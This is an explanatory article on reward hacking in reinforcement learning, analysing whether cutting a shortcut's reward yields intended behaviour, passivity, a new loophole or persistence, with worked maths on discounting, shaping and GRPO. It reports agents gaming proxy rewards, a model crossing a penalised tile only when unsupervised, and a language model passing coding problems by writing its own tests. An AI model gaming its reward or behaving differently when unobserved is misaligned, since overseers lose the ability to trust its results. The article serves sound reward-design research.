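# Cutting the reward of a shortcut in reinforcement learning: intended behaviour, passivity or a new loophole

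## What is a rewarded shortcut, and what can follow when its reward is cut?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. A rewarded shortcut is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a racing boat that earned reward without racing.

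The boat was in CoastRunners, a video game in which people try to finish a course quickly and ahead of other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. The agent had therefore learned the better strategy under that reward, and there is no reason to think that longer training would have moved it out of the lagoon.

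An obvious repair is to reduce the reward for the targets, but Clark and Amodei did not report trying this. They suggested learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and transferring learning from other racing games. So the standard example of a rewarded shortcut doesn't show whether the boat would have responded to a smaller reward by racing, sitting still, finding points somewhere else, or continuing to circle.

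### Policies, rewards and returns

An *episode* is one complete run, here one race. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, for example "steer left when a target is on the left". Training adjusts this rule. A *reward* is the number that follows an action, such as the points for a target, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected return. "Expected" means averaged over chance, which can affect both the game and the policy.

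Most training methods count later rewards for less, which is *discounting*. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99, a target that the boat will hit a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 percent of its points. A *terminal reward* arrives once, when the episode ends. If the designer added a terminal reward of 50 for crossing the finish line, it would be worth about 18 from a hundred steps away, while the boat can earn points in the lagoon within a few seconds.

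*Exploration* means trying actions that the current policy does not favour. A boat that has never left the lagoon has never received the reward for finishing, so it cannot learn from that reward, however large it is.

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *true reward* measures what the designer wanted. In CoastRunners, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward would have been something like finishing time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the race as a small grid that records both rewards. The boat moves around a ring of eight cells, four of which contain an arrow. Entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction earns 3 points, every step subtracts 1, and the episode lasts 100 steps. The agent sees only this proxy reward. The true reward, which is hidden from the agent, is clockwise motion around the track minus anticlockwise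 motion.

A lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Stepping on and off a single arrow cell for eight steps also earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Over the whole episode either habit brings in about 50, and only the laps move the hidden score. (The original game was worse than this, since there the loop paid strictly more.)

Current language models can still learn the shortcut on this grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the grid to text and used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on it. The two largest models stepped back and forth on one cell, and their visible reward settled at about 22 while their hidden reward stayed near 0. A much larger model, with no training on the grid, drove proper laps and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The visible reward therefore barely distinguishes the two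 behaviours. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed well-behaved boats to start from and trained them on the true return, because agents trained only on the proxy reward find the loop on their own.

Researchers call a reward for intermediate progress a *shaping reward*. DeepMind (2020) uses this idea to explain the boat race, in which the reward for targets changed which policy was optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) similarly describes the agent as collecting an intermediate target repeatedly and never completing the lap. This is a fair account of the incentive, but the targets were already part of the game, not a training aid added by OpenAI.

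### Ways to make a shortcut pay less

A *cut* is any change that lowers the reward a shortcut earns. The simplest cut is a smaller reward, but this can fail, as the boat grid shows. If an arrow cell gives a reward of p instead of 3, eight steps of lapping (the intended behaviour) and eight steps of looping (the shortcut) both earn 4p − 8, so no value of p makes laps the better choice. To separate them, the designer has to reward the repetition itself less, for instance by giving no reward for a cell until the boat has visited the other three.

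An added penalty leaves the payment alone and subtracts something for an act that goes with the shortcut, such as driving the wrong way. It lowers the return only where it applies. Another of Leike and colleagues' grids offers a shorter path to the goal across a tile that costs 30 points when a supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is absent, with even odds of each. The agent can see which is the case. The hidden score charges the 30 points every time. When Çağatan and Zhao trained their 14-billion-parameter model there, it reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one. Unsupervised crossings are the only source of that difference, and 15 points is what a model would lose by crossing the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. (Çağatan and Zhao stopped this run before it had fully converged.)

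The designer can also end the episode when the agent uses the shortcut. This works like a penalty equal to the reward the agent would have collected afterwards, so a boat with many rewarded targets ahead loses a lot, while one that faces only step penalties gains by stopping. Leike and colleagues make the same point about off-switches. If shutdown means a return of 0, an agent has reason to avoid it when its expected future reward is positive and to seek it when that reward is negative. In an island grid where both the goal and the water end the episode, most of Çağatan and Zhao's models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because a short episode incurred fewer step penalties than a long, aimless one.

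Raising the reward for the alternative, for example with a bonus for finishing, leaves the shortcut's reward unchanged, so it is not strictly a cut. Both changes make racing more attractive relative to circling, but only a cut makes circling less attractive relative to sitting still, which is one reason to distinguish them.

A designer could instead change the environment, by walling off the lagoon or stopping the targets from reappearing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boat's loop depended on both the layout and the reappearing targets. Either change makes the shortcut impossible, whereas cutting its reward leaves it available but less rewarding. If the boat stops circling after such a change, the result doesn't show how agents respond to a smaller reward.

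### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

*Redirection* means that the policy learns the intended behaviour after the cut, so the boat races. *Passivity* means that the policy avoids acting. For example, the boat might stay at the start because crashes now lose more reward than targets earn. Passivity can also mean stalling or playing for a draw in games, or *abstention* (declining to answer) in language models. A *substitute loophole* is a different unintended behaviour that replaces the shortcut, such as circling a second cluster of targets further up the coast. *Persistence* means that the boat keeps circling the original targets despite the reduced reward.

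| Outcome | Use of the shortcut | Intended behaviour | Activity | Main source of proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | falls | rises | stays high | the intended task |
| Passivity | falls | stays rare | falls | little reward, few costs |
| Substitute loophole | falls | stays rare | usually stays high | a new unintended behaviour |
| Persistence | hardly changes | stays rare | stays high | the shortcut, at its new price |

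A developer is most likely to watch the second column, since the shortcut prompted the change. Its entry is the same whether the boat now races, has stopped or has found another loophole.

The true reward distinguishes redirection from the other outcomes, but it may not distinguish those outcomes from each other. In the boat grid, an agent that pushes against a wall for the whole episode and an agent that loops both have a true reward of 0, though their proxy rewards are −100 and about +50. Telling passivity from persistence therefore requires counting what the agent did or breaking down the proxy reward by source.

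Totals of the proxy reward from before and after a cut are not comparable, because the circling boat scores less once the targets give less reward, even if its behaviour has not changed. The measure used to compare behaviour has to stay fixed when the training reward changes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) does this by training agents on a redesigned reward and scoring them on the original one.

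Substitute loopholes are the hardest outcome to measure, because the designer has to measure something nobody has thought of yet. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of agents in a car-racing game, tracks finishing place, time in contact with other cars and time off the legal track. It includes off-track time because some agents had already gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. An agent that exceeds a limit on contact or off-track time counts as last, and the limits come from the highest values among five training runs of GT Sophy, an established racing agent. The design is sensible, but a new loophole may show up only when a person watches the episodes.

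Watching the agent also helps catch good scores reached for the wrong reason. In the off-switch grid, the intended agent neither seeks nor avoids interruption. One of the large models that Çağatan and Zhao tested there reached the estimated maximum score on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

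Results also need reporting run by run, because training starts from random numbers and the same reward can produce different policies from different starting points, or *seeds*. On the island grid, one seed of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the result did not hold across seeds. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents with 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in a study of cuts it could hide the effect being studied. If a penalty makes one run in five go passive, dropping the worst quarter would remove those runs.

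### What counts as good evidence

The most informative experiment is a controlled sweep, which trains agents at several values of one reward and holds everything else fixed. It can show at what value behaviour changes and whether the change is gradual or sudden. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of racing drones, comes close to this. It varies the coefficient on a penalty for flying near opponents and, at each value, runs four trained checkpoints in four-drone races. It reports lap time and the share of gates passed separately, which distinguishes slow drones from those that crash. Raising the coefficient made flight safer but slower, and the team chose 0.01, at which the drones completed over 89 percent of races. However, the coefficient also scales the penalty for an actual collision, so the sweep changes both penalties at once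 and cannot show which one caused the change in behaviour.

Comparisons of a few reward designs are more common but less informative. Devidze, for example, trains agents in the same small environments under several complete reward functions. Such a comparison shows which design does better, but it leaves the values in between untested. When the designs differ in more than one reward, it also cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

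Developers' anecdotes, the last kind of evidence, show that an outcome can happen, and many of the best-known shortcuts, including the boat, were first reported this way. But anecdotes rarely include a comparison run, and people retell the surprising ones, so they are a poor guide to how often an outcome occurs. They also reveal little about how much to cut a reward. A developer who lowers it, sees the agent behave as intended and moves on has tried only one value, and doesn't know whether half the change would have been enough or twice the change would have stopped the agent from acting at all.

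## When does the intended behaviour pay more than the shortcut and more than doing nothing?

Suppose that an agent has three choices in an episode. It can take the shortcut, which always earns s. It can attempt the intended task, which earns R if it succeeds, with probability p, and costs L if it fails. Or it can do nothing, for a return of 0. If training finds the best policy, the agent will attempt the task only when two conditions hold:

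pR − (1 − p)L > s

pR − (1 − p)L > 0

A *break-even point* is the value of p at which two behaviours have the same expected return. The attempt breaks even with the shortcut at p = (s + L)/(R + L) and with doing nothing at p = L/(R + L). A cut lowers s, so it lowers the first break-even point but doesn't change the second, which doesn't depend on s.

### A worked example

Suppose success earns a reward of R = 1 and failure brings a penalty of L = 0.5. The attempt then breaks even with doing nothing at p = 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time is just below that threshold, and its attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. Doing nothing is better than that whatever the value of s, so the agent should keep using the shortcut while s is above 0 and do nothing once s is below 0. At p = 0.5 the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so any s below 0.25 makes the intended behaviour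 the best of the three.

| Shortcut's reward (s) | Best choice at p = 0.3 | Best choice at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | shortcut | shortcut |
| 0.1 | shortcut | intended task |
| −0.1 | nothing | intended task |

Once the cut is large enough for the agent to drop the shortcut, what it does instead depends on p, R and L. The weaker agent stays passive whether s is −0.1 or −10, so cutting further doesn't help. It would attempt the task if R were raised above about 1.17, if L were lowered below about 0.43, or if an easier version of the task raised p above 1/3. Forbidding inaction would also work in this example, because the agent should then choose the attempt, with an expected reward of −0.05, over the shortcut at −0.1.

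Suppose the designer can't tell the shortcut from an honest failure and penalises both by an extra 0.5. L then rises to 1, and the value of p at which the intended task breaks even with doing nothing rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The agent with p = 0.5, which would have switched to the intended task if the penalty had applied only to the shortcut, now gains nothing on average by trying it.

In most real tasks, p also varies between situations, so the best policy may attempt the easy cases and skip the hard ones. The same calculation determines when a game-playing agent should settle for a draw and how confident a language model must be for answering to be worthwhile.

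### Step costs, delay and repetition

Many designers subtract a small amount from the reward at every step so that the agent doesn't dawdle. If the attempt takes n steps with a penalty of c each, its expected return falls by nc. Ten steps at 0.03 each would turn the 0.25 from the example into −0.05. The penalty discourages idling only if the agent can't avoid it by standing still or quitting. If standing still carries no penalty, or if the agent can quit at once, doing nothing still earns 0 and is the better choice. If the agent can't quit and standing still is penalised for 100 steps, doing nothing earns −3 and the attempt is far better.

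Discounting favours the shortcut over the intended behaviour whenever the shortcut's reward comes sooner. Gao (2021) gives two reasons for discounting in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. People prefer the same reward earlier, and the future may not arrive, so γ = 0.9 can represent a 10 percent chance of never reaching the next step. Suppose the shortcut gives a reward of 5 after two steps and the intended task gives 10, with certainty, after a hundred. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worth 5 × 0.99² = 4.90 and the task only 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66. Cutting the shortcut's reward to 4 isn't enough, because it would still be worth 3.92. The reward has to fall below about 3.73 before the task is worth more. Alternatively, the designer could leave the shortcut's reward at 5 and shorten the task to 70 steps, which would make the task worth 4.95.

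These figures assume that the agent can use the shortcut only once, but the boat in CoastRunners could hit its targets repeatedly. A reward of r on every step forever has a discounted value of r/(1 − γ), which is 100r at γ = 0.99. A repeatable shortcut is therefore worth more than the same task, valued at 3.66, if it gives a reward of more than about 0.037 per step.

A lecture from the University of Illinois gives a more familiar version of the choice, between $60,000 now and $1,000 a year for ever. With inflation at 3.8 percent, next year's $1,000 is worth about $962 today, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.962. At that rate the annual payments are worth about $26,000 in total, so the lump sum is better. At γ = 0.99 they would be worth $100,000 and would be the better choice. The two options are worth the same at a γ of about 0.983. A designer who changes the discount factor,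 perhaps only to make training more stable, may therefore also change which behaviour is best.

A short loop near the goal can require a very deep cut. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked through a case with three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. Moving from the start to the midpoint earns a, moving from the midpoint to the goal earns g, and stepping back earns roughly nothing. Going straight to the goal has a return of a + γg. Stepping back once before finishing has a return of a + γ²a + γ³g. The direct route is better only if

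a < g(1 − γ²)/γ

which at γ = 0.99 means that a must be less than about 2 percent of g.

Kostrikov and colleagues were studying *adversarial imitation learning*, in which an agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as an expert's. With one common formula for that reward and a fully trained discriminator, a would be about 63 percent of g. An agent that maximised this reward would keep stepping back and forth even though the expert never did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) analyses a similar loop in which only every other step earns reward. This loop earns more than finishing when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62, and designers rarely choose a value that low.

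Intermediate rewards can also help make the intended behaviour optimal, if the designer places them for that purpose. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for the lowest discount factor at which the target behaviour remains optimal. In a corridor of 60 cells, with the goal at the far end and a subgoal every three cells, this limit was about 0.95 when every subgoal carried the same reward. It fell to about 0.82 when the rewards rose towards the goal, because each step forward soon brought a better reward and the agent had less need to look far ahead. In a version with a separate reward for every cell, the limit fell to about 0.21. The researchers note that all the intermediate rewards in that version were negative, which kept the agent from preferring them to the goal.

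### When the agent can end the episode

As with the off-switches, an agent that ends an episode early misses any later rewards and avoids any later penalties. Whether the per-step reward is positive or negative can therefore determine what the agent does, even when that reward carries no information about the task.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, reduces the choice between continuing an episode and ending it early to two environments, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Both have three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can alternate between the first two states until time runs out, or move from the second to a final state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Counting one reward per move, staying to the end earns 10 in EarlyTerm+ and leaving at the first opportunity earns 2. In EarlyTerm−, the same behaviours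 earn −10 and −2, so leaving early is better.

The suite tests algorithms that learn from human data, including three implementations of the best-known adversarial imitation learning method. Freire and colleagues trained each one on demonstrations from an optimal expert, using 15 seeds. Two implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− but failed in EarlyTerm+. The demonstrations showed the right behaviour in both tasks, so the failures came from the sign of the reward that each implementation tended to learn. A researcher who tested an implementation only on the task it succeeded in could easily have concluded that it had learned from the demonstrations, when the success came from this bias.

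In one comparison, Jena and colleagues separated the effect of the reward's sign from that of the demonstrations by fixing the discriminator's output, so that every step earned the same reward whatever the agent did. They trained agents in five small grid worlds. With a constant positive reward, the success rate was 0 percent in all five. With a constant negative reward, it depended on what ended the episode. In an empty room where only reaching the goal ended the episode, agents succeeded every time, although all they could learn about the goal was that reaching it stopped the losses. In a room with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success, they succeeded 38 percent of the time according to the results table, but the text gives 25 percent, the rate to expect from an agent that heads for the nearest door. In a task that required opening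 a red door and then a blue one, but ended as soon as the blue one opened, they never succeeded.

How strong the pull towards an exit becomes depends on the size of the step reward. Gao's notes describe a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. The robot moves as intended 80 percent of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Both exit rewards stay fixed while the reward for entering any other cell changes:

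- **Above 0:** the best policy avoids both exits and wanders for ever.
- **Between −0.0221 and 0:** the robot heads for the +1 exit and takes no risk of slipping into the −1 exit, even if it has to bump into a wall many times.
- **Between −0.4278 and −0.0850:** the robot takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts some risk of ending at −1.
- **Below −1.6284:** from most cells the robot makes for the nearest exit, including the one worth −1.

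If a designer starts with a positive step reward, a moderate cut could end the wandering and send the robot to the right exit, while too large a cut could make the wrong exit attractive. Sowerby and colleagues used a grid of the same kind to test how often random rewards would make their target route optimal. They drew about ten million reward functions, each giving every cell a value between −1 and 1, and only about 5,000 made the route optimal.

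The same reversal occurs in simulated and physical robots. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, trained controllers to balance a double pendulum, a task in which each step earns up to 10 and a fall ends the episode. Subtracting 10 from the reward for every step preserved the ranking of individual steps but made all the rewards zero or negative. The average return in the MuJoCo simulator, measured on the original scale, fell from about 5,501 to 36 with one algorithm and from about 8,662 to 36 with another. The results after the subtraction barely varied across 12 training runs, so a few unlucky seeds don't explain the drop. The controllers had learned to fall over as soon as possible, which is sensible when falling carries no penalty and prevents further negative rewards.

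Kobayashi also ran three trials on a physical robot that hung from a bar and had to swing. Its reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure when a motor drew too much current. The usual rule counts all reward after the end of an episode as 0, so the policy converged on exceeding the current limit as quickly as it could. The models that walked into the water in the island grid had a similar incentive.

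One remedy is to penalize the bad exit. With 100 steps left, a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, quitting avoids a total penalty of 10, so the penalty for quitting has to exceed 10. It must apply only to the bad exit, since the same penalty for finishing would discourage finishing too. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a value for the state after an episode ends instead of fixing it at 0. Jena and colleagues' own version of that method succeeded 26 percent of the time in the room with four doors. They attribute this to its failure to distinguish between exits. A learned reward that could be positive or negative, depending on whether a step resembled the expert's, succeeded 97 percent of the time.

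### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards for progress, but these can create new shortcuts. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 on every step and receives 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 by stepping forward and back, and repeat this without limit. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

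Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards safely. The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), called its *potential*, which might measure closeness to the goal. When action a takes the agent from x to x′, it receives the extra reward

F(x, a, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. For the bicycle, without discounting, each step forward now adds 3 and each step back subtracts 3. Going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the original penalty for two steps, so circling no longer gains reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general intuition that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero.

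With discounting, the extra rewards over an episode of n steps come to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If the potential at the end of an episode is 0, what remains is −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. The extra reward lowers all returns from a given starting state by the same amount and cannot change their order.

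For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot remove a shortcut that is already optimal. In the model with three choices, when s = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the returns are 0.4 for the shortcut, 0.25 for the attempt and 0 for doing nothing. If the starting state has a potential of 2 and each choice leads to an end with potential 0, the returns become −1.6, −1.75 and −2, so the shortcut is still best by the same margin. In CoastRunners, a potential based on progress along the course would reward the boat for moving forward and penalise it for moving back. These would cancel out over a full circle in the lagoon, but the boat would still earn the same reward for hitting the targets. Its circles came from the game score itself, so shaping would not prevent them as it would have prevented the cyclist's, which came from the progress bonus.

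Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment works. A cut that removes an optimal shortcut has to change which policy is best, so it cannot have this guarantee.

Kobayashi cites the theorem to support the view that subtracting a constant from every step should not change the optimal policy. This is true if the subtraction never stops. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 10 from every step is the same as shaping with a potential of 1,000 everywhere, since 0.99 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −10. But a fall ends the episode, where the potential has to be 0, so the formula subtracts 1,000 on the step when the pendulum falls, which is the discounted total of all the subtractions that a controller would otherwise escape by falling. Kobayashi's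 reward subtracted only 10 on that step.

Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates of future return already include the potential. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess, and may help an agent discover sooner that the intended task yields more reward than the shortcut, but only if it does.

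## Why can learning stall even when the intended behaviour pays best?

The break-even calculations assume that training finds the best policy, but an agent learns only from behaviour it tries, as with the boat that never left the lagoon. Training on a shortcut makes this worse because each update that favours the shortcut makes the agent try alternatives less often. If an agent attempts the intended task in 1 percent of episodes, about half of all 64-episode batches contain no attempt and so provide no information about the task's reward.

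### A policy that takes the shortcut 94 percent of the time

Suppose that an agent picks one of three behaviours at the start of each episode. It holds a number θ for each behaviour, its preference, and a *softmax* function turns the preferences into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the preferences in the direction that raises the average reward. The expected change in the preference for behaviour i is proportional to

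πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the reward for that behaviour and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. A preference rises when the behaviour earns more than average, and it rises faster when the agent uses that behaviour often.

In this example, an agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.94, does nothing with probability 0.05 and attempts the intended task with probability 0.01. Doing nothing earns a reward of 0, and attempting the task earns 0.25 on average, as in the earlier example with p = 0.5. The designer then cuts the shortcut's reward to either −0.2 or +0.1.

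| Behaviour | Probability | Change in preference, shortcut at −0.2 | Change in preference, shortcut at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.94 | −0.0136 | +0.0033 |
| Passivity | 0.05 | +0.0093 | −0.0048 |
| Intended task | 0.01 | +0.0044 | +0.0015 |

When the shortcut's reward is cut to −0.2, the average reward is about −0.19, so doing nothing, which earns 0, is well above average. Attempting the intended task is further above average, but the agent does nothing five times as often, so its preference for passivity rises about twice as fast as its preference for the intended task. With a cut to −1, the preference for passivity would rise about four times as fast as the other. With a very deep cut, the difference between earning 0 and earning 0.25 hardly matters, and the agent shifts towards whatever else it already does most.

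When the shortcut's reward is cut to +0.1, the average reward is about 0.097. The reward for passivity is below this average, so the agent's preference for it falls. The shortcut's reward is only just above average, but the agent uses the shortcut so often that its preference for it still rises about twice as fast as its preference for the intended task. A shallow cut therefore protects against passivity but initially strengthens the shortcut faster than the intended behaviour, while a deep cut drives out the shortcut but initially favours passivity.

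The intended task can still overtake a behaviour that leads early. If every update follows the formula exactly, with a step size of 1, the cut to −0.2 takes passivity from 5 times as common as the intended task to about 14 times as common. By then the agent does nothing in about four out of five episodes. But the average reward has risen close to 0, so passivity has little advantage left, and the intended task overtakes it after roughly 140 updates. After the cut to +0.1, the intended task needs roughly 700 updates to overtake the shortcut, although the shortcut only goes from 94 times as common as the intended task to about 101 times. In this example, the intended task takes the lead sooner after the deeper cut, but a designer who checked the agent after 80 updates would have concluded that this cut had made it passive.

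Some theory supports this optimism. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that exact updates of this kind reach the best of a fixed set of choices, and that the shortfall after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. However, one of the bounds used in the proof becomes almost useless if the probability of the best choice gets very small. For tasks with many steps, *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a case in which learning is extremely slow even though the best policy takes the same action in every state where it has a choice.

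Real training must also estimate the average from samples. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the basic method still finds the best choice at any constant learning rate. However, some faster variants can keep sampling one inferior choice forever after an unlucky early run.

The example also makes learning easier by letting the agent attempt the whole task in a single choice. A boat has to make many moves in a row to finish a race. If it moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step, it completes ten forward moves in a row about 35 percent of the time, but at 0.5 it does so about once in a thousand tries. A period of passivity can therefore make the intended behaviour much rarer than it was before the cut.

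### Agents that gave up before finding the goal

Older work on control tasks shows that a small penalty on action can prevent an agent from discovering a large reward. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) studied continuous mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to reach a goal at the top of another. The reward for reaching the goal is 100, and the penalty for an acceleration of a is 0.1a² at each step. Accelerating fully throughout a failed episode of 1,000 steps therefore gives a total penalty of 100. Until the car has reached the goal, it gets a better return by accelerating less, so the updates can teach it to stay still, even though the best policy accelerates enough to reach the goal and receives a reward much larger than its penalties.

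Colas and colleagues tested Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm with two networks: an actor, which chooses an action, and a critic, which estimates the return from it. In 1,000 trials of each version, DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 percent of trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42 percent with noise added to the actor's parameters. An exploration method that ignored the reward and looked for varied behaviour reached the goal in about 3,800 steps on average, often in its opening phase, when its policies were essentially random. The goal was therefore easy to find by chance, and learning from the reward made it hard to reach.

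An agent can still fail to learn after it finds the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) showed this in *The problem with DDPG* with an even simpler task. The agent moves along a line, with no penalty for moving, and earns a reward as soon as it steps to the left of its starting point. They trained DDPG with 10,000 seeds and a random action on 10 percent of steps, and about 1 percent of the runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In those runs the actor always moved right, even though its random actions kept finding the reward.

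Success depended on when the agent first found the reward. Every run that found it within 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 percent of those that still hadn't found it after 1,600 steps. Matheron and colleagues then replaced the agent's own exploration with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, but the stuck runs remained stuck. DDPG updates its actor using the slope of the critic's estimate at the actor's current preferred action. In a stuck run the estimate was flat there, so examples of better actions elsewhere had no effect. Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm whose policy keeps some randomness, solved the task almost immediately. This deadlock is a weakness of DDPG and its close relatives, not of reinforcement learning in general.

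### How early termination adds local optima

An agent can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that is worse than the best one but better than all similar ones. A method that makes only small improving steps cannot leave it.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots the total penalty for every setting of a simulated pendulum's controller, which has one adjustable number. The penalty at each step is the squared angle from upright plus a weighted term for effort. The best setting, near −0.1, balances the pendulum. A second low point, near 0, leaves it hanging, which takes almost no effort. Raising the weight on effort brings the penalties at the two low points closer together and makes a search more likely to settle on the second. Hämäläinen and colleagues note that too large a penalty for effort easily produces the equivalent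 in a simulated human body, which is lying on the ground.

Ending the episode when the pendulum tilts too far removes the hanging solution, because the episode stops before the pendulum can hang. But it also creates a new local optimum at 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over to avoid further costs, much like Kobayashi's controllers. Although balancing is still the best policy, the agent may learn to end the episode early if it starts on the wrong side of the hump between the two settings. A bonus for every step survived, or a penalty for termination, makes the curve much smoother. So does replacing the costs with rewards that are never negative, but in a related test that replacement slowed the search.

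The same change in reward can therefore produce different behaviour depending on where training starts, and a policy that has already learned a shortcut may be a poor starting point for learning the intended behaviour.

### When a smaller payment makes no difference

Many developers now train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which the size of a cut can drop out of the update altogether. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an *advantage*,

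Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. As a proof in *MO-GRPO* (2025) spells out, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves this kind of advantage unchanged, because the average and the spread change with it.

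For example, a group might contain 16 answers to a programming problem, of which 4 use a shortcut and 12 fail and earn 0. If the shortcut earns 1, each shortcut answer has an advantage of about +1.68 and each failure about −0.56. Cutting the shortcut's reward to 0.01 leaves these advantages unchanged. In practice, a tiny constant is added to the standard deviation σ, but it matters only for very small rewards. If the shortcut earns 0, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no useful signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer earns the same. Below 0 the signs reverse, and each shortcut answer has an advantage of about −1.68 whether it earns −0.01 or −10.

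Reversing the signs also makes the 12 failures more likely. That may help the model stop using the shortcut, but the group contains no real solution to reinforce.

The result changes once the group contains correct answers. Suppose that 4 of the 12 failures are instead correct answers that earn 1. The shortcut then has a negative advantage if it earns less than 1/3, the average reward of the other 12 answers. Cutting its reward to 0.5 leaves the advantage slightly positive, and cutting it to 0.25 makes the advantage negative. If only one of those 12 answers is correct, the shortcut has to earn less than 1/12. A partial cut therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time, and least well on hard problems, where shortcuts are often the only answers that pass.

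Normalisation can also strengthen the effect of a small cut. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If one answer is a shortcut and the other a real solution, rewarding the shortcut slightly less than the solution has the same effect as giving it no reward.

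Developers can leave out the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division changes what the training optimises, while subtracting the average does not. Without the division, halving the shortcut's reward in the group of shortcuts and failures would halve the push towards the shortcut. The cut would therefore slow the learning of the shortcut without reversing it.

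In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued training a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own tests. At the start, about 24 percent of its answers used shortcuts. At each step, the researchers applied a stricter check to the eight groups with the fewest passing answers. A detected shortcut earned either 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, or −2.5. In the last ten of 40 steps, 46 percent of answers were still shortcuts with the reward of 0.5, compared with 0.04 percent with −2.5.

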